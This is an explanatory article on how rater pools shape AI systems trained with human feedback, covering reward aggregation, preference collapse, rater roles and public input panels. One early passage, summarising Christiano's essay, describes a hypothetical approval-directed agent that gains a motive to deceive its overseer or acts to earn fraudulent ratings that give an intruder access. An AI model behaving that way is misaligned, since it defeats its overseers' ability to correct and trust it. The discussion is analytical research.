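# Whose approval counts when an AI is trained on human ratings

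## What does it mean to train an AI on people's approval?

Developers usually build an AI assistant in two stages. First they train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, after which it can reproduce almost any kind of writing, good or bad. Then they adjust it so that people approve of its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those comparisons, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind.

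A rater is anyone whose judgement of an output is used to train an AI on approval or to rank AI systems. Raters can be hired workers, ordinary users or other AI models, and the rater pool is the set of raters whose judgements end up in the data. An approval-based objective is a training goal or decision rule that favours whatever raters approve of, or would probably approve of. "Approval" has no definite meaning in such an objective until someone specifies whose approval counts, and a different choice can produce a different system.

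### One overseer

The simplest version has a single rater. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which reproduces a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a human called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls Hugh the overseer and Arthur's behaviour approval-directed. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks actions for the outcomes they lead to.

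Hugh does very little rating, because Arthur works from a prediction of what Hugh would say. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur must make in a fraction of a second. Christiano also saw a safety benefit. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions only superficially, Arthur would be half-hearted and people would soon notice, whereas a machine with a mistaken goal has a reason to hide the mistake. But Arthur acts only on what looks good both to him and to Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions.

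Nearly everything about Arthur therefore comes from Hugh, including whether Arthur stays approval-directed, since Hugh can approve or disapprove of changes to how Arthur decides. The specification identifies Hugh only by name, so if Arthur relies on a question-answering system that understands ordinary language, a designer can replace Hugh with another overseer by rewording the question. Christiano counted this as a strength because designers could move to wiser overseers step by step, but a mistake in the name would also change whom Arthur serves.

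Christiano considered what might happen if Hugh's specification accidentally picked out some other rational being. That being would lose its influence as soon as Hugh noticed anything odd and fixed the bug, so it would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, giving Arthur a motive to deceive him. Christiano did not think this very likely, because a botched attempt to specify Hugh would probably pick out nothing intelligent and fail harmlessly.

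Christiano was less comfortable with versions of Arthur that learn from examples. Instead of using a written definition of Hugh's approval, Arthur consults a record of past ratings and takes the action he predicts will be rated highest. "Hugh's approval" then means whatever somebody types into the record, and Christiano warned that this might be someone other than Hugh. If Arthur expects fraudulent ratings, he may start acting to earn them before any have been entered, and in the worst case those actions are what give the intruder access. Christiano regarded most of these cases as obscure, and they probably are for one Hugh with his own terminal. They look less obscure for current systems, which learn from examples supplied by teams of contractors or by anyone with an account.

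Consulting Hugh is also difficult in practice. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, rejects the algorithms that Christiano later proposed for building such agents but thinks the approval idea may be worth saving. Byrnes adopts the researcher Abram Demski's reading, in which today's Hugh has to judge each plan because he would reject a plan to brainwash him. But a useful agent might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than any human could inspect. Arthur therefore needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and Byrnes doesn't yet have an answer for what happens when the substitute disagrees with the real Hugh.

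### From one overseer to a pool

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on a learned substitute for people's approval. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving them the score. A person watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor learned from these choices, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks.

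The formal model in that paper has "a human overseer", but the experiments used several raters. Contractors given one or two sentences of instruction supplied most of the ratings. An author rated two of the robotics tasks because time was short, and the authors also rated the more novel behaviours, such as a backflip. Christiano and colleagues attributed the irregular progress of one simulated robot to a single contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. They also named inconsistency between contractors on the same run as one possible reason why human feedback sometimes did worse than synthetic feedback in the Atari games.

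Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, brought the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
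2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The researchers used reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts to make the language model produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to broader human values. In a preliminary check, labellers who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original labellers did, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals. The check does not show how the model would fare with wider groups of users,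 or on questions where people disagree.

### How votes become a reward

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two or more outputs and a record of which one the rater preferred. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. To turn comparisons into scores, they and most of their successors used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

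P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

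Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of raters prefer A, and d is the reward gap, training minimises −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)). The slope of this expression is σ(d) − p, so the minimum is at σ(d) = p, and the fitted gap is the vote share expressed as log-odds, d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one underlying reward, so it cannot distinguish raters who all waver and lean slightly towards A from a firm majority for A facing a firm minority. Either pool could produce a 62% share for A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the rater's identity as hidden context because it affects the ratings, but developers combine them anonymously and don't give it to the reward model. They prove that, given enough comparisons of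 randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others. Coyne lists aggregation as a separate step in the pipeline, where designers who have several ratings of one output might choose majority rule. The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues implies that designers who skip this step still get an aggregation rule, Borda count, without having chosen it.

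Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a newer method, needs no separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF, developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with the penalty weighted by a number β. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues rearranged the known formula for the best possible model under that objective. The reward gap between two answers then equals β times the difference in how much training has raised the log-probability of each. They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fitted the language model directly to the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler and more stable. DPO still learns from the same raters' comparisons, so the makeup of the rater pool matters just as it does in RLHF.

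### Three populations

"The people whose approval counts" can refer to three groups: everyone the system affects, everyone whose ratings the developer would accept if they offered them, and the rater pool, whose ratings enter the data. For InstructGPT, the people affected included OpenAI's customers and the readers of whatever those customers generated. The people eligible to rate it were contractors who could pass the screening test, and the rater pool was a team of 40.

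*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) uses the word "standing" for having one's views included in a system's ethics. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. Fast driving saves them time, but the extra energy use and pollution fall largely on people who have no say. Standing can also be granted too widely, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from any Twitter users who talked to it, and they quickly taught it obscenities. Baum argues that designers cannot leave the AI to decide who has standing, because any procedure for deciding this must start by counting somebody's views. Developers recruit raters in very different ways, but all of them choose whose views count.

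Ratings can also mislead when the raters are sincere. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer students lose advice they needed to see how they could afford college. The comparisons used in training record which answer a rater preferred, but not how much depended on it.

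### The same opinions, two winners

A small example shows the effect of the rater pool. Two groups, X and Y, compare two answers, A and B. In group X, 90% prefer A, while in group Y only 20% do. Everyone rates honestly, and nobody changes their mind. Two developers draw their pools from these groups in different proportions.

| | Pool with 60% X, 40% Y | Pool with 30% X, 70% Y |
|---|---|---|
| Support for A | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% |
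| Fitted reward gap, A minus B | ln(0.62 / 0.38) = +0.49 | ln(0.41 / 0.59) = −0.36 |
| Favoured answer | A | B |

The sign of the gap changes when group X makes up three sevenths of the pool, about 43%. Near that point, a shift of a few percentage points in recruitment can reverse the result, while farther away even a large shift changes only the size of the gap. The makeup of a pool therefore matters most on questions where groups disagree sharply and neither dominates.

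Optimisation then amplifies whatever the pool favoured. Suppose the trained model gives answer A with probability q. Its expected reward is q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B), which is highest at q = 1 whenever r(A) is larger than r(B). A model that maximises this reward without restraint therefore gives A every time, so 62% support becomes 100% of outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% majority, which has the same effect.

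In practice, RLHF penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. With this penalty, the odds of A against B in the trained model equal the odds in the starting model multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is again the reward gap and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 62% of the time, matching the first pool. If β is 0.1, the first pool yields A 99% of the time and the second pool under 3%. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives A only 10% of the time and β is 1, training on the first pool raises that to about 15%, so most outputs still go against the pool's majority.

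Xiao and colleagues show that a model trained with the standard penalty matches the raters' shares in general only if β is 1 and the starting model favours no answer over another. They consider the second condition practically impossible for a language model. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, the starting probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. They call the extreme result, in which minority preferences all but vanish, preference collapse. They propose a different penalty that rewards variety, and in their tests it cut a measure of the mismatch between language model and reward model by 29% and 41%. This kind of penalty makes the output resemble the reward model more closely, but it doesn't correct a reward model produced by a lopsided pool of raters.

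Matching the raters' shares is not always desirable either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a common misconception, nobody wants a language model to assert it in half of its answers. On a question of fact, always giving the answer most raters prefer is reasonable if the raters tend to be right. The case for doing so is much weaker on a question of taste or values, where the 38% have made no mistake, and weaker still if the majority exists only because of how the developer chose the raters.

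The mix of raters can shift without the developer planning it. Suppose that among 100 raters, 30 from X and 70 from Y, 41 prefer A and 59 prefer B. The mix could shift through a selection effect, which is a difference between those who rate and those who could have rated, caused by how raters enter, leave or lose their place. If 31 Y raters with preferences typical of Y stop taking part, perhaps because the model's own answers put them off, A overtakes B. It could also shift through a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many false identities to gain more influence than one participant should have. If all 100 genuine raters stay and 19 fake accounts vote for A, A also overtakes B.

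## Who is chosen to rate AI models, and on what grounds?

A developer who assembles a rater pool should be able to say why these people's judgements count. Coyne distinguishes three possible answers. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may supply evidence about something the designers don't know, such as whether a medical answer is correct or whether most people would find a joke offensive. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even when the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne calls these "models" of annotation, but "roles" is less easily confused with language models and reward models.

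Anyone who collects ratings must decide whom to select, what to ask, how to check the answers and how to combine them. Each role calls for different choices. The evidence role has two rows below because facts and community opinions need different raters.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers, or measure agreement among raters | One verdict per item, with disagreement treated as noise |
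| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement among raters | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check fits, because people really do differ | The share of raters who hold each view |
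| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check fits | A moral question, with majority rule as a starting point |

### Extending the designers' judgement

The contractors who rated InstructGPT in 2022 served as an extension of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the rating instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Applicants ranked outputs that the researchers had also ranked, flagged sensitive speech in a test set, and wrote answers to sensitive prompts for the researchers to score. The researchers set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with their own judgements, so applicants who often disagreed with them were unlikely to be hired.

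Earlier OpenAI projects worked in much the same way. In 2019 researchers used about 100 of their own comparisons to brief raters, and in 2020 a team training a model to summarise text aimed for the best possible summaries "according to our judgments".

If raters stand in for the designers, the designers can overrule or drop a rater who disagrees with them. Coyne even thinks complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced here, since people who resemble the designers may be best at predicting what the designers would say. Whether the designers' views should decide depends on the subject. A company's reputation depends on how its assistant talks, so it has a fair claim to choose between an excited and a neutral tone. Its claim is much weaker on politically divisive questions, where a few employees would be deciding for everyone else. Even there, using raters as an extension of the designers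 has the merit of making it clear who is responsible for the result.

### Supplying evidence

In 2022, Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote. It didn't filter them by agreement, though it banned a small number whose work was very poor, and it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on the money spent as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

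Condorcet's jury theorem gives that hope some mathematical support. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time and errs independently of the others. A majority of 11 raters is then right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding raters also helps less if they share their mistakes. Anthropic kept a Slack channel open for discussing hard cases with the workers, which Coyne sees as mildly self-defeating because the researchers' views could influence judgements that were supposed to be independent. He grants that it may have been necessary to keep the work going.

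Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that a person's social position affects what they can know. People often fail to foresee how an output would harm a group they don't belong to, so a pool of raters looking for harms needs variety more than proportional representation. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about one rater in a proportional pool of 100, and that rater might never see the output that would harm the group. Designers do need a proportional pool when they want to estimate what a whole community thinks. Raters in that pool need only be part of the sample and don't need special knowledge.

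Most pipelines discard any record of how a rater's background bears on a judgement. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and to say which parts of their identity or experience had felt relevant. The exercise encouraged workers to slow down, imagine other people's positions and admit the limits of what they knew. It was also emotionally demanding, because workers had to disclose personal matters to justify a rating. A session of two labelling rounds took 32 minutes on average, on a platform designed for quick tasks. The study is too small to show whether these explanations would improve a trained model, but it shows that workers can supply information that a preference alone leaves out.

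The boundary between evidence and extension is not always clear. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind asked raters whether an answer had broken particular rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Coyne classes this as evidence, since the presence of financial advice looks like a matter of fact. But the researchers chose the rule, so the raters were reporting facts about whether answers met the researchers' own standard.

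### Holding authority

A rater's authority depends on who the rater is, unlike evidence, which carries weight because of what the rater says. A lone contractor has no authority over an AI company or its users, but Coyne thinks a group could acquire some under two conditions. Its members must be a random or representative selection of the population, as in the legislatures chosen by lottery that some political philosophers favour. The developer must also agree, at least implicitly, to accept what the group decides. The raters would then be a kind of "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice.

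One objection is that raters can't have independent power over the developer, because the developer sets up the process and the raters answer to it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies, give them a remit and then don't interfere. A developer could do the same after choosing which values to ask about and how to combine the answers.

His clearest example from practice is jury learning, a 2022 method for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The system learns to predict the label each rater would give. The developer then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions, and the system combines the predicted labels of that "jury". Its designers observed that no classifier can make every user happy and concluded that "we have to make a choice". Coyne also puts in this category a 2024 training method that prioritizes whichever groups the model has served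 worst, because its designers defended it on grounds of equality.

Jury learning only partly fits the authority role. The method doesn't require a jury that resembles the population, so a developer could try several juries and keep the one whose answers it liked. But it makes the jury's makeup an explicit setting, which others can inspect and change without collecting new ratings. The developer still has to justify that setting on other grounds.

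### Roles that clash

Suppose a company says its raters represent the public, but picks them for their agreement with its staff, coaches them with worked examples and overrules them when they stray. The raters' claim to authority rested on their independence, which the company has removed. Coyne therefore calls it flatly inconsistent to mix authority, where raters decide on the public's behalf, with extension, where they apply the company's own judgment.

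Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater can't report both what the company considers harmful and what really is harmful unless the two coincide. The exception is when the designers only want to get the facts right or to follow the community's opinion. They should then choose raters who know the subject or the community, not raters who are good at guessing what the designers think.

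Raters' judgments can carry authority and also be evidence of what is true. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are drawn from the public at random. But a rater may find it hard to look for the truth and represent other people at the same time.

Raters themselves can be unsure whose judgment they are meant to give. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A labeller could take this as a request to apply company policy, to give a personal opinion or to report what most people think. If labellers interpreted it differently, the reward model learned from a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne conjectures that this may partly explain why raters in the field so often disagree, and he calls for experiments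 on how instructions change ratings.

Coyne worries more about misleading public accounts. A company that says it deferred to experts or to the public shifts some of the responsibility for the result to them. If the company kept control through screening and review, most of that responsibility is still its own, and Coyne compares its claim of deference to laundering.

Coyne proposes separating the questions and giving each its own pipeline. Designers would settle style, people with the relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative group would decide on political controversies. This would take more computation, and somebody would still have to weigh conflicting values against each other. The political category also looks too broad. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US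 presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but would leave the decision to representatives of the public, who could vote to have the assistant withhold an established fact.

### Who rates now

Most of these cases are from 2022 or earlier. Rating work now involves crowdsourcing platforms, specialist data firms, members of the public and AI models. Published documents describe some of these much better than others.

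Toloka, a firm that supplies human ratings, has described how it built a preference dataset of 1,242 pairs for a research evaluation in 2025. Its annotators compared pairs of answers on five criteria and wrote a short justification, which took about 10 to 15 minutes. The firm limited each person to 30 tasks a day because some people were completing far more than others. It also told annotators to skip any task that would take more than half an hour or that required university-level knowledge of a field. This is sensible for general annotators, but it leaves the hardest questions out of the data, so a developer who wants better answers about cancer treatment would need specialists. The dataset is small and is not a leading laboratory's training data, so this example may not reflect how OpenAI or Anthropic collects ratings.

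Developers' documents can be more informative about rules than about raters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on it or propose changes. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Outsiders have influenced it through feedback forms, published criticism and studies of public opinion.

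OpenAI deliberately leaves the details of training out of the Spec, because training methods may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Readers can therefore learn from the Spec what behaviour the company wants, but not who judged the outputs, how OpenAI chose those raters, or how much of the judging was automated. OpenAI may publish these details elsewhere, so their absence from the Spec doesn't prove secrecy. Still, someone who objects to a model's behaviour can check it against a published rule more easily than trace it to a group of raters. Similarly, a user's complaint leaves a public trace if it leads OpenAI to rewrite a rule, but a user's rating of one answer may not.

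### AI raters and written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares outputs in place of a person. Coyne reports that early studies found this worked about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and was much cheaper. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a prominent version, people write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model judges which of two outputs follows them better.

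Coyne thinks this mixture of roles works because it divides the labour. The designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles. The AI model supplies evidence, drawn from its training text, about what the words in those principles mean and when they apply. Human judgement therefore still enters the ratings. The people who wrote that text shaped the AI rater's sense of what counts as harmful, though nobody selected them for the purpose. So did any human raters whose preferences the developer used to train it.

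The constitution also needs a rule for combining its principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) highlight Anthropic's statement that the model draws a single principle each time it compares outputs. Suppose a constitution has ten principles, each equally likely to be drawn, and seven of them favour output A. Output A then wins about 70% of the comparisons. If the drafters add a principle that almost duplicates an existing one, the shared idea gets nearly twice its former weight, whether or not they intended this.

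Principles leave raters a good deal of freedom, which Buyl and colleagues call alignment discretion. They imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate, and a rater with three principles to apply: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. One answer lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour. A second sends the user to a doctor, and a third tells the user to relax and get some sleep. A rater who picks an answer has ranked the principles, but the preference data records only the pick.

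Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion in two safety datasets, one of them from Anthropic's 2022 work. They judged that raters had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce the raters' priorities, but those priorities did not reliably carry over to language models trained with RLHF. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as released, also departed significantly from the human preferences. Newer models may match them more closely. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with an AI model can't assume that keeping the same written principles will preserve the raters' priorities.

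Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to apply vague principles to unforeseen cases. Courts build up precedents slowly and have time to review and correct them. A rater's judgement has no such check, and once a model has learned from it, the effect can spread to millions of conversations.

### OpenAI's public panel

A company can also ask the public what its rules should be. When OpenAI released an earlier version of the Model Spec, it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a first step toward much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about that size. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English.

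Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts rather than the Spec itself. OpenAI had selected these prompts because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, participants ranked four candidate answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions and had used GPT-4o to generate the fourth.

To compare participants' rankings with its own rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking served as this "Model Spec Ranker", participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

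The 80% figure measures agreement with one AI model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced its reading and could have raised its agreement with the participants. The figure is also based only on rankings of the four answers, although participants could write down what else they wanted from an answer. OpenAI had also compared raters with its own standard for InstructGPT in 2022, using a 75% cut-off, but too much disagreement then counted against the rater, whereas in 2025 it could count against the rule.

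OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec where the disagreement was greatest. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In another, a researcher read the responses and drafted edits, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things the automated procedure missed, such as a case where participants would have wanted the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the responses of a much larger panel this way.

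Internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred some and set others aside. One adopted change, quoted by the vendor website OwnYourAI, allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. According to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, OpenAI declined to act on two preferences with considerable support among participants. It kept its restrictions on tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and it deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development.

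### From preferences to reasons

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of what the same participants wanted from each answer. For every prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Language models then removed criteria that they classified as unclear, contradictory or irrelevant. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

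The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. An answer's score on the full version depends on the criteria it meets:

score = sum of (average rating × fourth root of the number of raters), divided by the highest achievable score

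The fourth root gives a little extra weight to criteria that more people rated. A criterion with an average rating of +5 from 16 people contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated +10 and nobody else saw (10 × 1 = 10). A different root would give that lone participant more or less influence, and Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine the ratings.

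The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and its makers warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. Compatibility is also hard to achieve. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the assistant should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many readers would agree with that affirmation, but it is hard to reconcile with avoiding personal opinions.

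Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so a score can match a group's average ranking fairly well and still be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

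Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI involves the public earlier. As Coyne describes it, an outside body selects the principles, and an AI model applies them. The body is chosen because it is representative or has some other source of legitimacy. The AI model's ratings then extend that body's judgement instead of the company's. This avoids a weakness in OpenAI's study, where researchers inferred general rules from people's reactions to particular answers and didn't ask the participants whether they endorsed those rules. But the outside body still depends on an AI rater to interpret its principles, with the discretion that Buyl and colleagues found.

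### Did the panel have authority?

Under Coyne's conditions, OpenAI's participants provided evidence about public preferences but had little or no authority. They had opted in, and the English requirement excluded most of the world's population. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers and decided afterwards which proposals to accept. It also said that proposals about rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others.

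OpenAI had a serious reason to keep the final decision. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and some risks appear only when millions of people use a system. Someone might reasonably like an answer that helps a campaigner write to one undecided neighbour but still oppose a service that writes a different letter to every voter in the country. OpenAI noted that its study wasn't designed to capture such effects and that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert input.

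That defence justifies the decision, but it also means that OpenAI never asked the participants the real question. A panel that had heard about the risks of mass persuasion and had time to discuss them might or might not have reached the company's conclusion. A representative panel chosen by lottery would also have a better claim to speak for the public than a survey of volunteers.

A panel can have some authority even if the company controls its agenda. An independent agency has real power within its remit even though a government wrote the remit. Similarly, a developer could announce in advance which rules a panel may change and which safety limits it may not cross, and then accept the outcome. If the developer keeps the right to reject any result it dislikes, the panel is only advisory. Even within a fixed remit, a developer could steer the result by choosing the prompts and candidate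 answers, so a panel with real authority would need some say over both.

### The case for deciding openly

Baum divides the design of any such system into three questions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). A developer answers all three whether it hires contractors, surveys the public or writes a constitution.

Children under 15, who are about a quarter of the world's people, and future generations can't join a rater pool, but their views may still deserve to count. If they are to count, the designer has to decide who speaks for these groups.

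Measuring people's views is difficult because people don't have one fixed set of them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The estimates ran from −6%, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless, and much of the variation seemed to come from the methods. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that asked how she thought she should drive would save energy. A chatbot developer faces a similar choice between the answers people pick in the moment and the criteria they endorse when asked.

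Aggregation can fail even with three raters. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no answer is preferred by a majority to both of the others. A standard reward model would give all three answers the same score, since each wins half of its comparisons, and the scores would not show the cycle. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's values in this implicit way.

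Seth Baum considers three reasons for consulting society. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, which is close to Coyne's authority role. Crowds may make better judgements than individuals, which is close to the evidence role. Designers may also hope that consultation will spare them from thinking about ethics. Baum rejects this last reason because any procedure has to start from somebody's views. For example, American women first got the vote through elections in which only men could vote. OpenAI makes the related point that an advanced AI's intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make.

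Baum concludes that designers can consult society or choose an ethical view directly, but that each approach needs its own justification. Designers' values already shape the consultation, so choosing directly is less of a loss to democracy than it sounds. It also makes criticism easier, because critics know whose decision they are disputing. But a small group then decides for everyone, and publishing the decision doesn't give the people it affects any power to change it.

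Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that designers can abuse the consultation itself. They could give standing to their allies, ask loaded questions or group people to favour one side, much as politicians redraw electoral districts. Some cases would be hard to detect. A designer might list several defensible ways to choose raters, work out which one would produce the preferred result, and defend that choice on principle. Baum fears that a biased consultation could make an AI company appear legitimate, as sham elections do for authoritarian governments.

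A developer could guard against this suspicion by publishing its reasons for choosing a pool of raters before it collects any ratings. It could also release the individual ratings, as OpenAI did with CoVal, so outsiders can check whether another reasonable choice of raters or weights would have changed the result.

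## How much does the makeup of the pool change the model, and can it be balanced?

The arithmetic with groups X and Y shows that the mix of raters can reverse a result, but not how far real groups differ. Measuring that requires ratings linked to the people who gave them, which few public datasets include. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected such ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about their background and how they wanted an AI model to behave, and described their ethnicity and religion in their own words. Of these, 1,396 then talked with AI models, usually in six conversations. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

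PRISM contains 8,011 of these conversations. The researchers asked each participant for two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial, so the dataset probably contains more disagreement than everyday use would produce.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because the order of the top ten models changed considerably even between random samples of 100 participants. Some also comes from the questions people asked, but Kirk and colleagues found that participants still disagreed about the answers to near-identical questions, such as whether God exists.

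### Differences between raters and between models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, avoided the problem of topics by drawing everyone's items from one set. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were offensive. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

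The finding that men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did refers to an odds ratio of 0.82, not an 18% lower score. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some level of toxicity, an otherwise similar man would have about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for liberals corresponds to 56% for conservatives, and a 50% chance for White participants corresponds to 59% for Black participants.

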